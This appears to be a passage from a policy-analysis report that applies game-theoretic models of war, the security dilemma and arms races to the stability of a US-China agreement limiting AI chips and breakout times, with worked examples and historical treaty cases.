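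Worst-case planning can turn a reserve of that milder kind into the dangerous kind. B may see the building and the staff without knowing how many chips are inside. The reserve might shorten A's breakout time by only one month. But if B plans for the largest stock the building could hold, it may cut its estimate by three months, and so react to chips that A never bought. McNamara warned of a similar reaction to missile defences, but the Soviet Union could at least count American missiles.

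The example leaves out several things that could slow the escalation. Reserves cost money, governments react slowly, and B may miss a small change or decide that it can live with the risk. More importantly, the example assumes that B wants the agreement to last. If B were considering a breakout, A's reserve might deter it by making a lead harder to keep. Whether a reserve prevents a breakout or provokes preparations therefore depends partly on the rival's intentions.

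### Whether a peaceful state can prove it

If B could show that it wanted only safety, A could tell which model applied. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that states can sometimes do this through costly signals, gestures that a hostile state would be unwilling to make. These signals work if trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

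Suppose B offers to give up part of its chip stock, losing 8 units of value. If B wants only safety, it values a lasting agreement at 10 and will make the offer. If it plans to win A's trust and then break out, it expects to gain 6 and will not make the offer. A can therefore infer from the offer which kind of state B is. A could not infer this from a sacrifice of 3, because either kind of B would make it. Neither kind would make a sacrifice of 12.

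Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A Soviet Union planning to attack Western Europe would have needed those divisions. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) treats the dilemma as a rational problem, not just a misunderstanding. A build-up is some evidence of greed, so a sensible rival becomes more suspicious when it sees one. Restraint can reduce suspicion for the same reason, and Glaser has argued that cooperation is sometimes the safer policy even for a purely self-interested state.

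Offensive realism, the opposing school, holds that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions because they can never be sure of them. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in a laboratory game and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This is evidence against the claim that reassurance never works. But laboratory players risk little compared with a government, which could lose its independence by trusting the wrong rival.

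AI may make the gap between the two kinds of state harder to exploit. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they see two difficulties. First, an aggressor might gain so much from a decisive lead that it would make almost any sacrifice now to look harmless. In the example, if a successful breakout were worth 50 units instead of 6, B would have to sacrifice more than 50 to prove its good faith, for an agreement worth only 10. Second, intentions can change, because new leaders take office and new power may tempt existing ones.

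Both difficulties are greatest if a decisive lead is certain. Patell and Guest point out that a rival will probably doubt that such a lead is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy anyone. Reassurance then only has to keep the rival's fear below the level that would lead the rival to act.

Besides sending a signal, handing over its reserve of chips lengthens B's breakout time, so A is safer even if B's next leader is hostile. But B would then respond more slowly to a breakout by A. Jervis advises dividing a large exchange into small ones. If A and B each give up one month of readiness at a time, either can stop when the other does, and they can reverse the spiral in the table without either taking a large risk.

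Rendall and colleagues propose a less demanding gesture: sharing research on how to keep AI systems under control, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They argue that this would signal a wish to cooperate, and that every state has an interest in its rivals not losing control of their AI. That interest makes sharing worthwhile but weakens it as a signal, because a state planning to break out would have the same reason to share.

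### The United States and China

American policy already has the elements of a security dilemma. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Washington supported American companies pursuing human-level AI while trying to slow China with chip export controls, introduced in October 2022. American officials regarded the controls as defensive, but their Chinese counterparts could reasonably see them as an attempt to keep China behind. A rival may also interpret a company's achievement as a government's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as evidence of American state power.

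Rendall and colleagues apply the security dilemma most directly, arguing that China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence and that American talk of a race could push it into one. Their evidence is that neither country shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Chinese leaders do not talk or act in public as if they were trying to build superintelligence first. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. In 2024, a US congressional commission proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, though the US government has since allowed some sales of advanced chips to China.

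This is reasonable evidence that China has not openly declared a race. It is much weaker evidence against a secret one, since a covert project would leave the speeches and published policies unchanged. Rendall and colleagues partly concede this with the words "at any rate in public". In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman make the related argument that the case for an American race assumes that rivals are racing too, and that an American project may help those rivals keep pace if they can steal the results.

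Other researchers dispute the label "arms race" but not the danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to reject the label because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports Paul Scharre's view that military spending on AI is growing far too slowly for an arms race, and that the competition is closer to an ordinary security dilemma. Much of the investment in AI is also commercial, and companies would build many of the same data centres even if neither government feared the other, so not every Chinese or American build-up is a reaction to the other side's.

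The strongest objection concerns China's aims. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) attributes the competition to the two countries' different preferences for world order, and accuses China of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations. If this is right, China could exploit American restraint. The trade record is a good reason to insist on verification, but it is weak evidence about AI, since a state may cheat on trade and still fear a race it could lose. Qi (2026), of Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that both countries see AI as a key factor in the future military balance, but a state would see it that way whether it wanted to dominate or only to be safe.

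Game theory does not settle the dispute either, because choosing which game to apply already requires a judgment about what the two governments want. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a game that the United States and China play only once, and finds that they sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. That game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In Jervis's alternative, the stag hunt, each hunter prefers to cooperate but gives up if he doubts that the others will.

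In the collection with Miles Brundage and others, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger is greatest when nobody can tell how close a rival is to human-level AI. She therefore favours faster development, provided that governments can see enough of one another's progress. Brundage replies in effect that speed leads competitors to neglect safety. The case for visibility does not depend on the case for speed, and an agreement could in principle provide visibility without speeding up development. It would be most useful to disclose the size of each country's chip reserve and the abilities of its unreleased models, but these are also among the things a government would most want to hide.

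## Why states do not simply reveal their capability

Secrecy hurt both states in the spiral between A and B. Each had at least three months to spare on the true figures, and they would have learned this from an honest exchange of numbers before either built a reserve. Both wanted the agreement to last, but neither could have announced its breakout time and expected the other to believe it.

Fearon (1995) raised the same puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Because war is destructive, both sides would do better to agree beforehand on the settlement that fighting would eventually produce. Fearon thought most explanations of war, including the security dilemma, missed this. Even if one state's build-up frightens another into attacking, that fear does not explain why the two did not negotiate.

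His example has two people dividing $100. Instead of agreeing on a split they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and both prefer any split that leaves each of them more than that. More generally, suppose A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost A and B the fractions *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> of what is at stake. Both then prefer any settlement that satisfies

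*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < A's share < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

This range exists whenever war is costly, provided the two sides can divide what they are fighting over and don't enjoy gambling. It can disappear if both are too confident. If two people are each sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. Fearon argues that fully rational opponents with the same information would not disagree like this, so at least one of them must have private information. But they could still share what they know and find a split that suits both, so private information explains the fight only if they also have a reason to mislead each other.

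### An offer to a rival of unknown strength

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar use a simple version of the standard bargaining model. State A makes state B a single offer, which B can either accept or reject by going to war. A does not know whether B is strong or weak.

Suppose the stake is worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10. A strong B would win 70 percent of the time, so it accepts nothing below 60. A weak B would win 40 percent of the time, so it would accept as little as 30. A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B is strong.

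| A's offer | If B is weak | If B is strong | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A keeps 70 | War, worth 20 to A | 50 |
| 60 | A keeps 40 | A keeps 40 | 40 |

A does better on average with the low offer, even though it brings a 40 percent risk of war. Writing *p*<sub>s</sub> and *p*<sub>w</sub> for the chances that a strong and a weak B would win, A should take the risk as long as

chance that B is strong < (*p*<sub>s</sub> − *p*<sub>w</sub>) ÷ (*p*<sub>s</sub> − *p*<sub>w</sub> + *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>)

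Here the threshold is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 percent. If each side lost 30 instead of 10 by going to war, the threshold would fall to 33 percent and A would make the generous offer.

The same arithmetic applies to a treaty if we replace war with a race. The 100 is now the benefits of an AI agreement, which A and B divide by deciding how many chips each may run. B expects 60 from a race if it can break out in eight months, and 30 if it needs twenty-four. A offers 30. If B can break out in eight months, it leaves and races, and A ends up with 20. Neither state has cheated, but both would have done better with a split of 61 for B and 39 for A.

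If A asked B how fast it is, a slow B would also say eight months, because being believed would double its share. Fearon shows that when B can make any claim without penalty, A makes the same offer whatever B announces. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was sincere, but a Russia that meant to back down would also have had reason to give it.

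A costly signal, such as Kydd's gestures of reassurance, is more convincing than a mere claim. Fearon's examples of costly signals include building weapons, mobilising troops and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who backed down. But the risk that makes these signals believable can also lead to war. In an AI agreement, a large chip reserve would be a convincing sign of a short breakout time, but it would also start the kind of spiral the signal was supposed to prevent.

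A state can also lose an advantage by proving that it has one. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan might have won concessions by sharing this information, but Russia would have had no reason to believe an announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prevent it. A state whose short AI breakout time depends on a secret training method has a similar problem, because the evidence needed to convince a rival might also let the rival copy the method.

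### Understating, overstating and staying vague

A state may want to understate its AI capability to avoid provoking a response. If state A learned that state B could finish in eight months, it might tighten export controls, restart its own training or try to sabotage B's project. B may also have acquired its chips illegally and be unable to reveal them without exposing its suppliers. In 1914 the German chancellor concealed how firmly Germany was backing Austria, partly because he feared Germany would look like the aggressor and British opinion would turn against it.

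The same power may want to overstate its capability, either to deter an attack or to get better terms. If rivals believe a government is months from a breakthrough, it can ask for a larger chip allowance than if they believe it is years behind.

B has reasons both to overstate and to understate its capability, so A cannot correct B's claims as it could if B always exaggerated by half. If B says its breakout time is twelve months, it may need less time and want to avoid alarm, or need more and want a better deal.

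Strength is also easier to prove than weakness. B can show that it has a powerful model by letting A's experts test the model, without revealing how it was trained. But no demonstration can show that B has nothing better, just as a tour of one data centre cannot show that there isn't another. An honest state therefore finds it harder to reassure a rival than to threaten one.

Vagueness may be the best policy if B faces more than one audience. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with two possible enemies, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other inclined to strike first if it is becoming strong. Any clear statement of its strength would encourage one of them. Whether ambiguity helps the country depends on how hawkish the enemies are and how good their intelligence is.

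States may create the uncertainty themselves. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* models two states that begin with no private information and choose how much to invest in their forces before they bargain. Each has reasons to keep the other guessing, even though this creates a risk of war. Suppose state B could build a secret AI reserve. If state A were sure that B had built one and offered generous terms as a result, B could accept them without spending money on the reserve. If A were sure that B had none and offered little, B might gain by building one and rejecting A's offer. A therefore can't remain certain either way, and B's choice has to stay unpredictable.

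### When ambiguity replaces weapons

Baliga and Sjöström (2008) show in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* that more openness is not always safer. In their model, a small power, B, may secretly try to build advanced weapons, and a big power, A, decides whether to attack. B does not know whether A is a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. In the open version of the game, a dove never attacks, a hawk always attacks, and an opportunist attacks only if B is unarmed.

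Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that A is a dove, a 50 percent chance that it is an opportunist and a 10 percent chance that it is a hawk. B loses 100 if A attacks it while it is unarmed, and 40 if it is armed. B also loses 12 if it starts a weapons programme, which has a 50 percent chance of success.

If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed B faces a 60 percent chance of attack and an armed B only 10 percent. B expects to lose 60 if it does nothing and 44 if it tries to arm, so it tries. If B keeps inspectors out, A cannot tell whether B is armed, so the chance of attack is the same in both cases. In the model's equilibrium, that chance is 40 percent, and B expects to lose 40 whether or not it tries to arm. B arms often enough to deter some opportunists, but not every time. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt" and mention Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons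 and Saddam Hussein's conduct as possible examples.

An armed B does not reveal its weapons, even though doing so could scare off the opportunists, because A also fears that B may be a "crazy" type who would share them with terrorists. Crazy types value the weapons more, so A would take the disclosure as a sign that B was one, and might attack for that reason.

Doves and hawks on A's side never lose from ambiguity about whether B is armed, because knowing would not change what they do, and B may arm less often when A does not know. Opportunists may prefer inspections, because uncertainty leads some of them to attack an armed B by mistake and others to leave an unarmed B alone. These mistakes can also make B worse off. If weapons are so expensive that B would not build them even if A could see whether it had them, A gains nothing by allowing ambiguity.

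The argument is a useful warning against demanding full disclosure without considering what a weak state would do next, but it applies poorly to an AI agreement between two great powers. In the model, B's weapons deter A because they can hurt an attacker as soon as B has them. A half-finished AI project doesn't protect B in this way, and if A suspects that B has one, A has a reason to act early. Ambiguity therefore helps B much less when A fears a breakout than when A would attack a weak rival.

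### Attacking a rival that is not arming

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power, and an adversary that can attack before the weapons are ready. If the adversary sees every investment, there is peace, because the threat of attack deters the state from investing. If some investments stay hidden, the state may be tempted to complete one in secret, and the adversary may attack without conclusive evidence.

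In a simplified version, suppose a finished programme would shift 40 units from A to B but use up 10 of B's. An attack would stop the programme, but A would lose 10 units and B would lose 20. A's intelligence would discover a programme 40 percent of the time and would never raise a false alarm.

If A never attacked without evidence, B would gain 6 on average by arming. But if B were certain to arm, A should attack even without evidence. If A always attacked, B would not arm, and the attack would be pointless. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. B arms about 36 percent of the time, and when A sees no evidence, it attacks 37.5 percent of the time. B is not arming in three-quarters of those attacks.

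A is acting rationally. When it sees no sign that B is arming, there is still a 25 percent chance that B is, so A's expected loss from holding back is 25 percent of 40, or 10, which equals its loss from attacking. B cannot protect itself by not arming, because A cannot tell an innocent B from one that has hidden its programme.

Mistaken attacks of this sort need three conditions:

- **A large effect on power.** In the example, B has no reason to arm if the programme would shift 30 units or fewer. Debs and Monteiro also give a simpler limit: a state will not arm if the discounted gain is no larger than the cost of the investment, even if nobody would respond.
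- **A low cost of war.** If an attack cost A more than 40, A would not attack even with proof. But B would know this and could arm freely.
- **A poor signal.** If A discovered at least half of all programmes, arming would no longer pay, and A would have no reason to attack without evidence. Intelligence does not have to be perfect to keep the peace.

In a response published by Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake says the model's main innovation is a lag between the investment and its effect on power, which opens a window for preventive war. That lag is the breakout time. Lake also says the model offers new insights into the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The invasion fits the pattern of war against a state that was not arming, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism, because President Bush began moving towards war well before the agencies wrote their estimate.

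Between the United States and China, leaving an agreement is a more likely response to a suspected breakout than an attack, because it would harm the responding state much less. If leaving caused A a loss of only 10 and prevented a loss of 40 when B was cheating, A would leave at the same 25 percent suspicion. But leaving would probably prevent less of A's loss than an attack does in the model, because B's project would continue and A could only try to keep up.

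### Do both sides have to be optimistic?

People often explain wars by saying that both governments expected to win. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay argued that rational governments could not fight because of such mutual optimism. They imagine Alice and Bob, who each roll a die, see only their own number and decide whether to bet that it is the higher one. They play only if both agree, and each then pays a small fee.

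Alice might be willing to play with a four because it is above average, but Bob would reason the same way and refuse to play with a three or less. If he agrees, he has at least a four, so Alice's four can only tie or lose, and she should wait for a five. Bob can work this out too, so a five is also too low, and eventually each would play only with a six. Then they would always tie and lose the fee, so neither plays at all. Likewise, if two governments both have good private reports about their armies, each should take the other's willingness to fight as bad news about its own chances of winning.

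Slantchev and Tarar reply that this result depends on letting either side impose peace on an opponent who prefers war. They say that in the standard model, war happens exactly when both sides are optimistic, meaning that A is confident enough that B is weak to make the low offer, and B is in fact strong. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, object that only B has private information in that model, and that A's "optimism" is really about whether B will accept. When they let either side start a war alone, one side's optimism is enough to create some risk of war, and war can begin even when neither side is optimistic.

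Much of this dispute is over what "mutual optimism" means. Both pairs agree that private information can lead to war if one side can start it alone. The 2011 version fits an AI treaty better, because a state can leave without its rival's permission. A treaty can therefore fail because one government thinks it would do well in a race, even if the other is sure that both would lose.

The dice game still suggests that A can learn something from B's decision to stay. If B could win a race openly, it would have a reason to leave, so its staying is some evidence that it cannot. This should reassure A a little about an open breakout, but it is almost no evidence about a covert one, since a state that was cheating in secret would stay too.

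There is little evidence that real leaders reason this way. Fearon notes that if they did, a rival's refusal to back down should make them less confident of winning, and he did not know of a clear case in which it had, though leaders do often change their minds about how determined a rival is. He suggests that disagreements about strength may come less from secrets than from the difficulty of judging it, with analysts drawing different conclusions from the same facts. The argument over OpenAI's loss curve was a disagreement of this kind.

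*War Is in the Error Term* objects more broadly that Fearon's conditions may be necessary for war but are also present between states that do not fight, so they cannot explain why a particular war broke out. Fearon accepts that secrecy and the lack of a world government are constant in international politics. His theory explains how bargaining can fail, but more specific models are needed to explain when it does.

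### When nobody is hiding anything

An agreement can also fail when both sides have complete information. In what Fearon calls a commitment problem, both sides prefer a bargain to war, but one of them will have a reason to break it later and cannot credibly promise not to.

Suppose A and B divide something worth 1 a year, and each values next year at 90 percent of this year, so the whole stream is worth 10. B would win a war 40 percent of the time now and 70 percent of the time from next year on. War would cost A 2. If A fights now, it expects 60 percent of the stream minus the cost of war, or 4. If A doesn't fight, B can offer it at most 1 this year. From next year B will be strong enough to leave A only 0.1 a year, which is worth 0.9 today. A fights because peace would bring it at most 1.9, less than the 4 it expects from war.

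Fearon's general condition for this preventive war is

*δp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − *δ*)<sup>2</sup>

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *δ* is the value of next year relative to this one, and *c* is the declining state's cost of war. If B's chances rose only to 45 percent, A would keep the peace. A does not have to fear an attack by a stronger B. It fears the terms it will have to accept once B is stronger.

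Inspectors cannot solve this problem, because A already knows the facts. Giving up some of its new strength would help the rising state more. Fearon points to an old European practice in which states that gained territory let their rivals gain some too. An AI power could similarly hand over chips or share a method, if the other side trusted that it had not kept a better method for itself.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to superintelligence. It argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it, and that commitment problems contribute more to this risk than private information does. That seems right if a lead would be decisive and lasting, since no promise about how the lead would be used would bind the winner. If leads are short or partial, the later shift in power is smaller and a bargain is easier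 to sustain. The two mechanisms also reinforce each other, as with Debs and Monteiro's adversary, which fears both a programme it cannot see and the bargaining power the programme would bring.

### What a race would reveal

In some theories of war, fighting solves the information problem. Both sides learn something about their strength from each battle, and they settle once their estimates agree. Fearon adds that a rising state may even seek a fight to show that it is stronger than others think.

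Fighting would reveal much less about AI. It might test drones or cyberweapons that use existing models, but it would not show how efficiently a laboratory trains new ones. The attacks on Iran in 2025 made even a nuclear programme harder to assess, because inspectors could no longer track the country's uranium. Leaving an agreement could have the same effect, since it would normally end inspections just as both sides began to change what they were doing.

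A race would eventually produce evidence of B's capability. If B released a much stronger model, A would learn that B's methods, chips or both were better than A had thought. But A would have trouble telling which, and by then B would already have the capability. Rivals would copy whatever they could learn from the release, so A's estimate would soon be out of date.

### The record of failed agreements

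If uncertainty about capability often destroyed agreements, we should find treaties that ended because one party suspected the other could break out quickly, despite little evidence of cheating. Five well-known treaty failures only partly fit this pattern.

| Agreement | How it ended | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan gave notice in 1934 and left at the end of 1936 | Japan wanted a larger fleet than the treaty allowed |
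| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | The United States left in 2002 | Missiles from other countries, such as North Korea |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | The United States left in 2019 | A banned missile that it accused Russia of deploying |
| Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994 | It collapsed in 2002 and 2003 | An alleged secret programme to enrich uranium |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | The United States left in 2018 | The deal's limits were too weak and would expire |

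North Korea is the closest match. In 2002 American officials had evidence that it was buying enrichment equipment, but they did not know how far the work had gone. The United States and its partners stopped promised oil deliveries, and North Korea expelled inspectors and left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had only moderate confidence that the enrichment programme still existed. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. The suspicion was well founded, and the case combines evidence of cheating with great uncertainty about capability.

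The Iran deal ended while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. President Trump argued that Iran could comply fully and still end up close to a breakout. His complaint was about capability, but it did not depend on hidden information, because the expiry dates for the limits were in the deal's text. It fits Fearon's account of commitment problems better than his account of private information.

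Arms control agreements have also survived suspected and proven violations. The United States concluded in the 1980s that a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviet government admitted this in 1989. The radar alone did not give the Soviet Union a missile defence, and the treaty lasted until 2002. The 1972 convention against biological weapons survived a huge secret Soviet programme that American officials suspected for years. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the programme, later said he had believed that the United States had one too. In that case suspicion led to cheating, but neither country left the treaty.

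These few famous cases suggest that a suspected capability seldom ends an agreement by itself, though the reasons governments give for leaving a treaty may not be their real ones. The cases also leave out the agreements that suspicion prevented. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union gave up on banning all nuclear tests because they could not agree on how many inspections a year were needed to check for secret underground explosions. They instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and went on testing underground.

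## Can uncertainty alone make an AI agreement unstable?

Two governments could lose an AI agreement that both want and neither has broken, if each reasons as follows:

1. We cannot rule out that our rival could break out very quickly.
2. We plan on the shortest breakout time we cannot rule out.
3. On that time, our warning margin is negative.
4. With a negative margin, we would do better to leave the agreement than to stay in it.
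5. Our rival is reasoning in the same way about us.

If uncertainty about a rival's breakout time were enough to destroy an agreement, even without evidence of cheating, the 1972 convention against biological weapons should have collapsed. The convention has no inspectors, and a laboratory can grow dangerous microbes within weeks in rooms that look like a vaccine plant. Its members cannot rule out a fast breakout by a rival, yet they have stayed in it for half a century. This may be partly because biological weapons would do little to decide a conflict between great powers, which might not be true of advanced AI.

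### The premises

The first premise is usually true, but "cannot rule out" could mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in three. The second premise is a choice of decision rule, and most other rules a government might use would not lead it to leave the agreement on the same facts. The third premise depends on A as much as on B, because A can lengthen the margin by responding faster, whatever B has hidden.

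The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which is also the weakest. A negative margin harms A only if B cheats, but if A leaves the agreement, B is free to race too. Suppose B could finish in eight months with hidden chips, while A would need ten to detect the project and respond. If A leaves, it can start at once, but B can then use all its chips and might finish in four months. A therefore has reason to fear a fast rival in an open race as well as under the agreement. The premise is most plausible for a state with many more declared chips than its rival, since an open race would favour it.

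Leaving may also be too slow to help. The START treaty of 1991, which Finke considers perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement, let a party withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Under such a clause, a state that feared a two-month breakout would stay bound for four months after the breakout could have succeeded. It could ignore the notice period, but it would then be breaking the treaty itself. A state also has a reason to wait, because it can still leave next month but may not be able to restore the agreement once it has left.

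The fifth premise can make an agreement less stable. If B expects A to leave, B may want to leave first, even if B is not worried about A's breakout time.

### Staying or leaving

To compare the two choices, let *q* be the chance that B cheats and *p* the chance that a cheat succeeds before A responds. A kept agreement is worth *V* to A, being beaten costs *L*, and leaving is worth 0. If the agreement survives a failed cheat, staying is worth (1 − *qp*)*V* − *qpL*, so A should stay as long as

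*qp* < *V* ÷ (*V* + *L*)

Suppose *V* is 1 and *L* is 9. A should then stay if the chance that B cheats and succeeds is below 10 percent. If A needs 90 days to detect a violation and respond, *p* is 16 percent in the earlier example, so A should stay unless it thinks B is more than about 62 percent likely to cheat. A worst-case planner sets *p* at 1 and leaves once it thinks B is more than 10 percent likely to cheat.

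These figures assume that leaving carries no penalty. If leaving starts a race that A values at −4, the limit on *qp* rises to (1 + 4) ÷ 10, or 50 percent. The figures also assume that the agreement keeps its full value after a failed attempt to cheat. If discovering the attempt ends the agreement and both states race, A has less reason to stay. The table gives the highest chance of cheating at which A should still stay.

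| | Leaving is worth 0 | Leaving is worth −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% of cheats succeed, and the agreement survives the others | 62% | 100% |
| 16% of cheats succeed, and the others end the agreement | 41% | 86% |
| Worst-case planning: every cheat succeeds | 10% | 50% |

Even the worst-case planner becomes five times as tolerant when the race is worse, although A has learned nothing new about B. So whether uncertainty about breakout time makes an agreement unstable depends on what A expects to happen without the agreement.

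Multiplying *q* by *p* is valid only if B's willingness to cheat is unrelated to its speed. But B has a fair idea of how fast it is, and has more to gain from cheating if it is fast. Suppose B will cheat if, and only if, it can finish within 90 days. The chance that B cheats and succeeds is then 16 percent, so A should leave if leaving is worth 0. Multiplying the overall chance of cheating, also 16 percent, by *p* gives only 2.6 percent, which makes staying look safe. A should therefore estimate how likely B would be to cheat if it were fast, not how likely it is to cheat on average.

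### How bad the race would be

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that an agreement is more stable if it greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe, because each side then loses more by abandoning it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out how long a violation could stay hidden without destroying restraint. They model two AI firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and if either firm gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that ends all profits. The firms can avoid this by pacing, or developing only as fast as safety research advances. But each firm sees the other's progress only after a lag, so either could race undetected for that long.

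In an illustrative case, a firm's profits grow at 40 percent a year when it races and fall at 30 percent a year when its rival does. Safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year. If getting ahead of safety research carries an annual risk of disaster below 5 percent, the firms cannot both keep to the pace of safety research, however short the detection lag. At 6 percent, they can if the lag is no longer than about eight months, and at 10 percent the limit is about 40 months. From 20 percent upwards, pacing can survive any lag because neither firm would want to race even if its rival couldn't see it. In all these cases, racing is also self-sustaining, since a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

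*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hit everyone. A higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which players deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it. A player that holds back alone still suffers the catastrophe if its rival deploys. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for both results. Above a certain level of catastrophic risk, pausing is a state's best response, but racing is the only stable outcome if governments fear a rival's victory more than catastrophe. The first paper's model explains well why one state would not stop alone. It explains less well why a state would leave a working agreement, because both states are then holding back and leaving would help create the danger they now avoid.

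A government may also overestimate the benefit of racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that estimates of this benefit should be lower even when opponents do not race, partly because a rival could steal the leader's model and people might lose control of the AI.

Yet a very dangerous race can undermine an agreement, because a threat to resume racing may not be credible. Gan models a pause in which a leader who catches the follower cheating can restart its own programme. In the model, if a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. By then the follower could catch up faster, so monitoring has to be more intensive, and after ten months it costs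 more than the agreement is worth. If the chance of catastrophe is 28 percent, the threat is credible from the start, but the agreement is worth so little that the countries would stop paying for monitoring within days.

### An agreement with a rival of unknown speed

Gan's main example uses invented payoffs and puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40 percent. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race openly. A successful secret advance gives the cheat 3.2 and its victim 0.6. Because a cheat that is caught in time gets only 1.0, a 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. If the follower needs twelve months to catch up, the monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, well below the 1.5 each gains from the agreement.

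Both countries in Gan's game know how fast the follower is, but the example can be extended to a leader who does not. Suppose the leader, A, thinks that the follower, B, probably needs twelve months to catch up, but may have as much computing power as A, in which case Gan puts the time at 4.4 months. Monitoring that would deter the faster B costs about 2.35, which is more than A gains from the agreement, so A will choose to race if it insists on deterring the fastest plausible rival.

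A could instead choose enough monitoring to deter a slow B and accept that a fast B would cheat and usually succeed. A would need slightly more monitoring than before, because the possibility that B is cheating gives A a reason to cheat too. On Gan's payoffs, this is still better for A than racing if the chance that B is fast is below about 25 percent. Below that threshold, the uncertainty ends the agreement if A plans for the worst case but not if A maximizes expected value. The threshold depends on Gan's assumption that being beaten is only a little worse than an open race. If defeat were disastrous and a race were not, A would prefer the agreement only if B were much less likely to be fast.

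### How a small fear can spread

An agreement can also fail because each side fears that the other will act out of fear. Thomas Schelling illustrated this in 1960 with an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) turned this idea into a game-theoretic model in *Arms Races and Negotiations*.

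Two states decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that holds back while its rival builds loses *d*. A state that builds pays a cost *c*, which only it knows, and gains a small amount *µ* if its rival has held back. Most states have costs above *µ* and would prefer that neither state builds. A few have costs below *µ* and will build whatever the rival does.

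Suppose *d* is 10, *µ* is 0.4 and costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8. Then 5 percent of states are committed to building. A state that gives its rival a chance *P* of building will build too if

*c* < (1 − *P*)*µ* + *Pd*

With *P* at 5 percent, the right-hand side is 0.88, so the 11 percent of states with a cost below 0.88 build. Each state can work this out, so it now sees an 11 percent chance that its rival will build. At that risk, 18 percent build, and repeating the reasoning raises the share to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 percent. Both states build for certain, although nine times out of ten neither is a committed builder and both would have preferred restraint.

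The fear spreads to every state if, for every cost *c*, the share of states with lower costs multiplied by *d* is at least *c*. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It fails if too few states are only slightly more reluctant than the committed ones. If the other 95 percent in the example all had costs between 6 and 8, the spread would stop at 5 percent. It would also stop early if being caught unarmed did less harm. With *d* at 5 instead of 10, only about 12 percent of states would build. Both sides must also be uncertain about each other's costs. If everyone knew one state's cost, the two could nearly always avoid the race, provided committed builders were rare.

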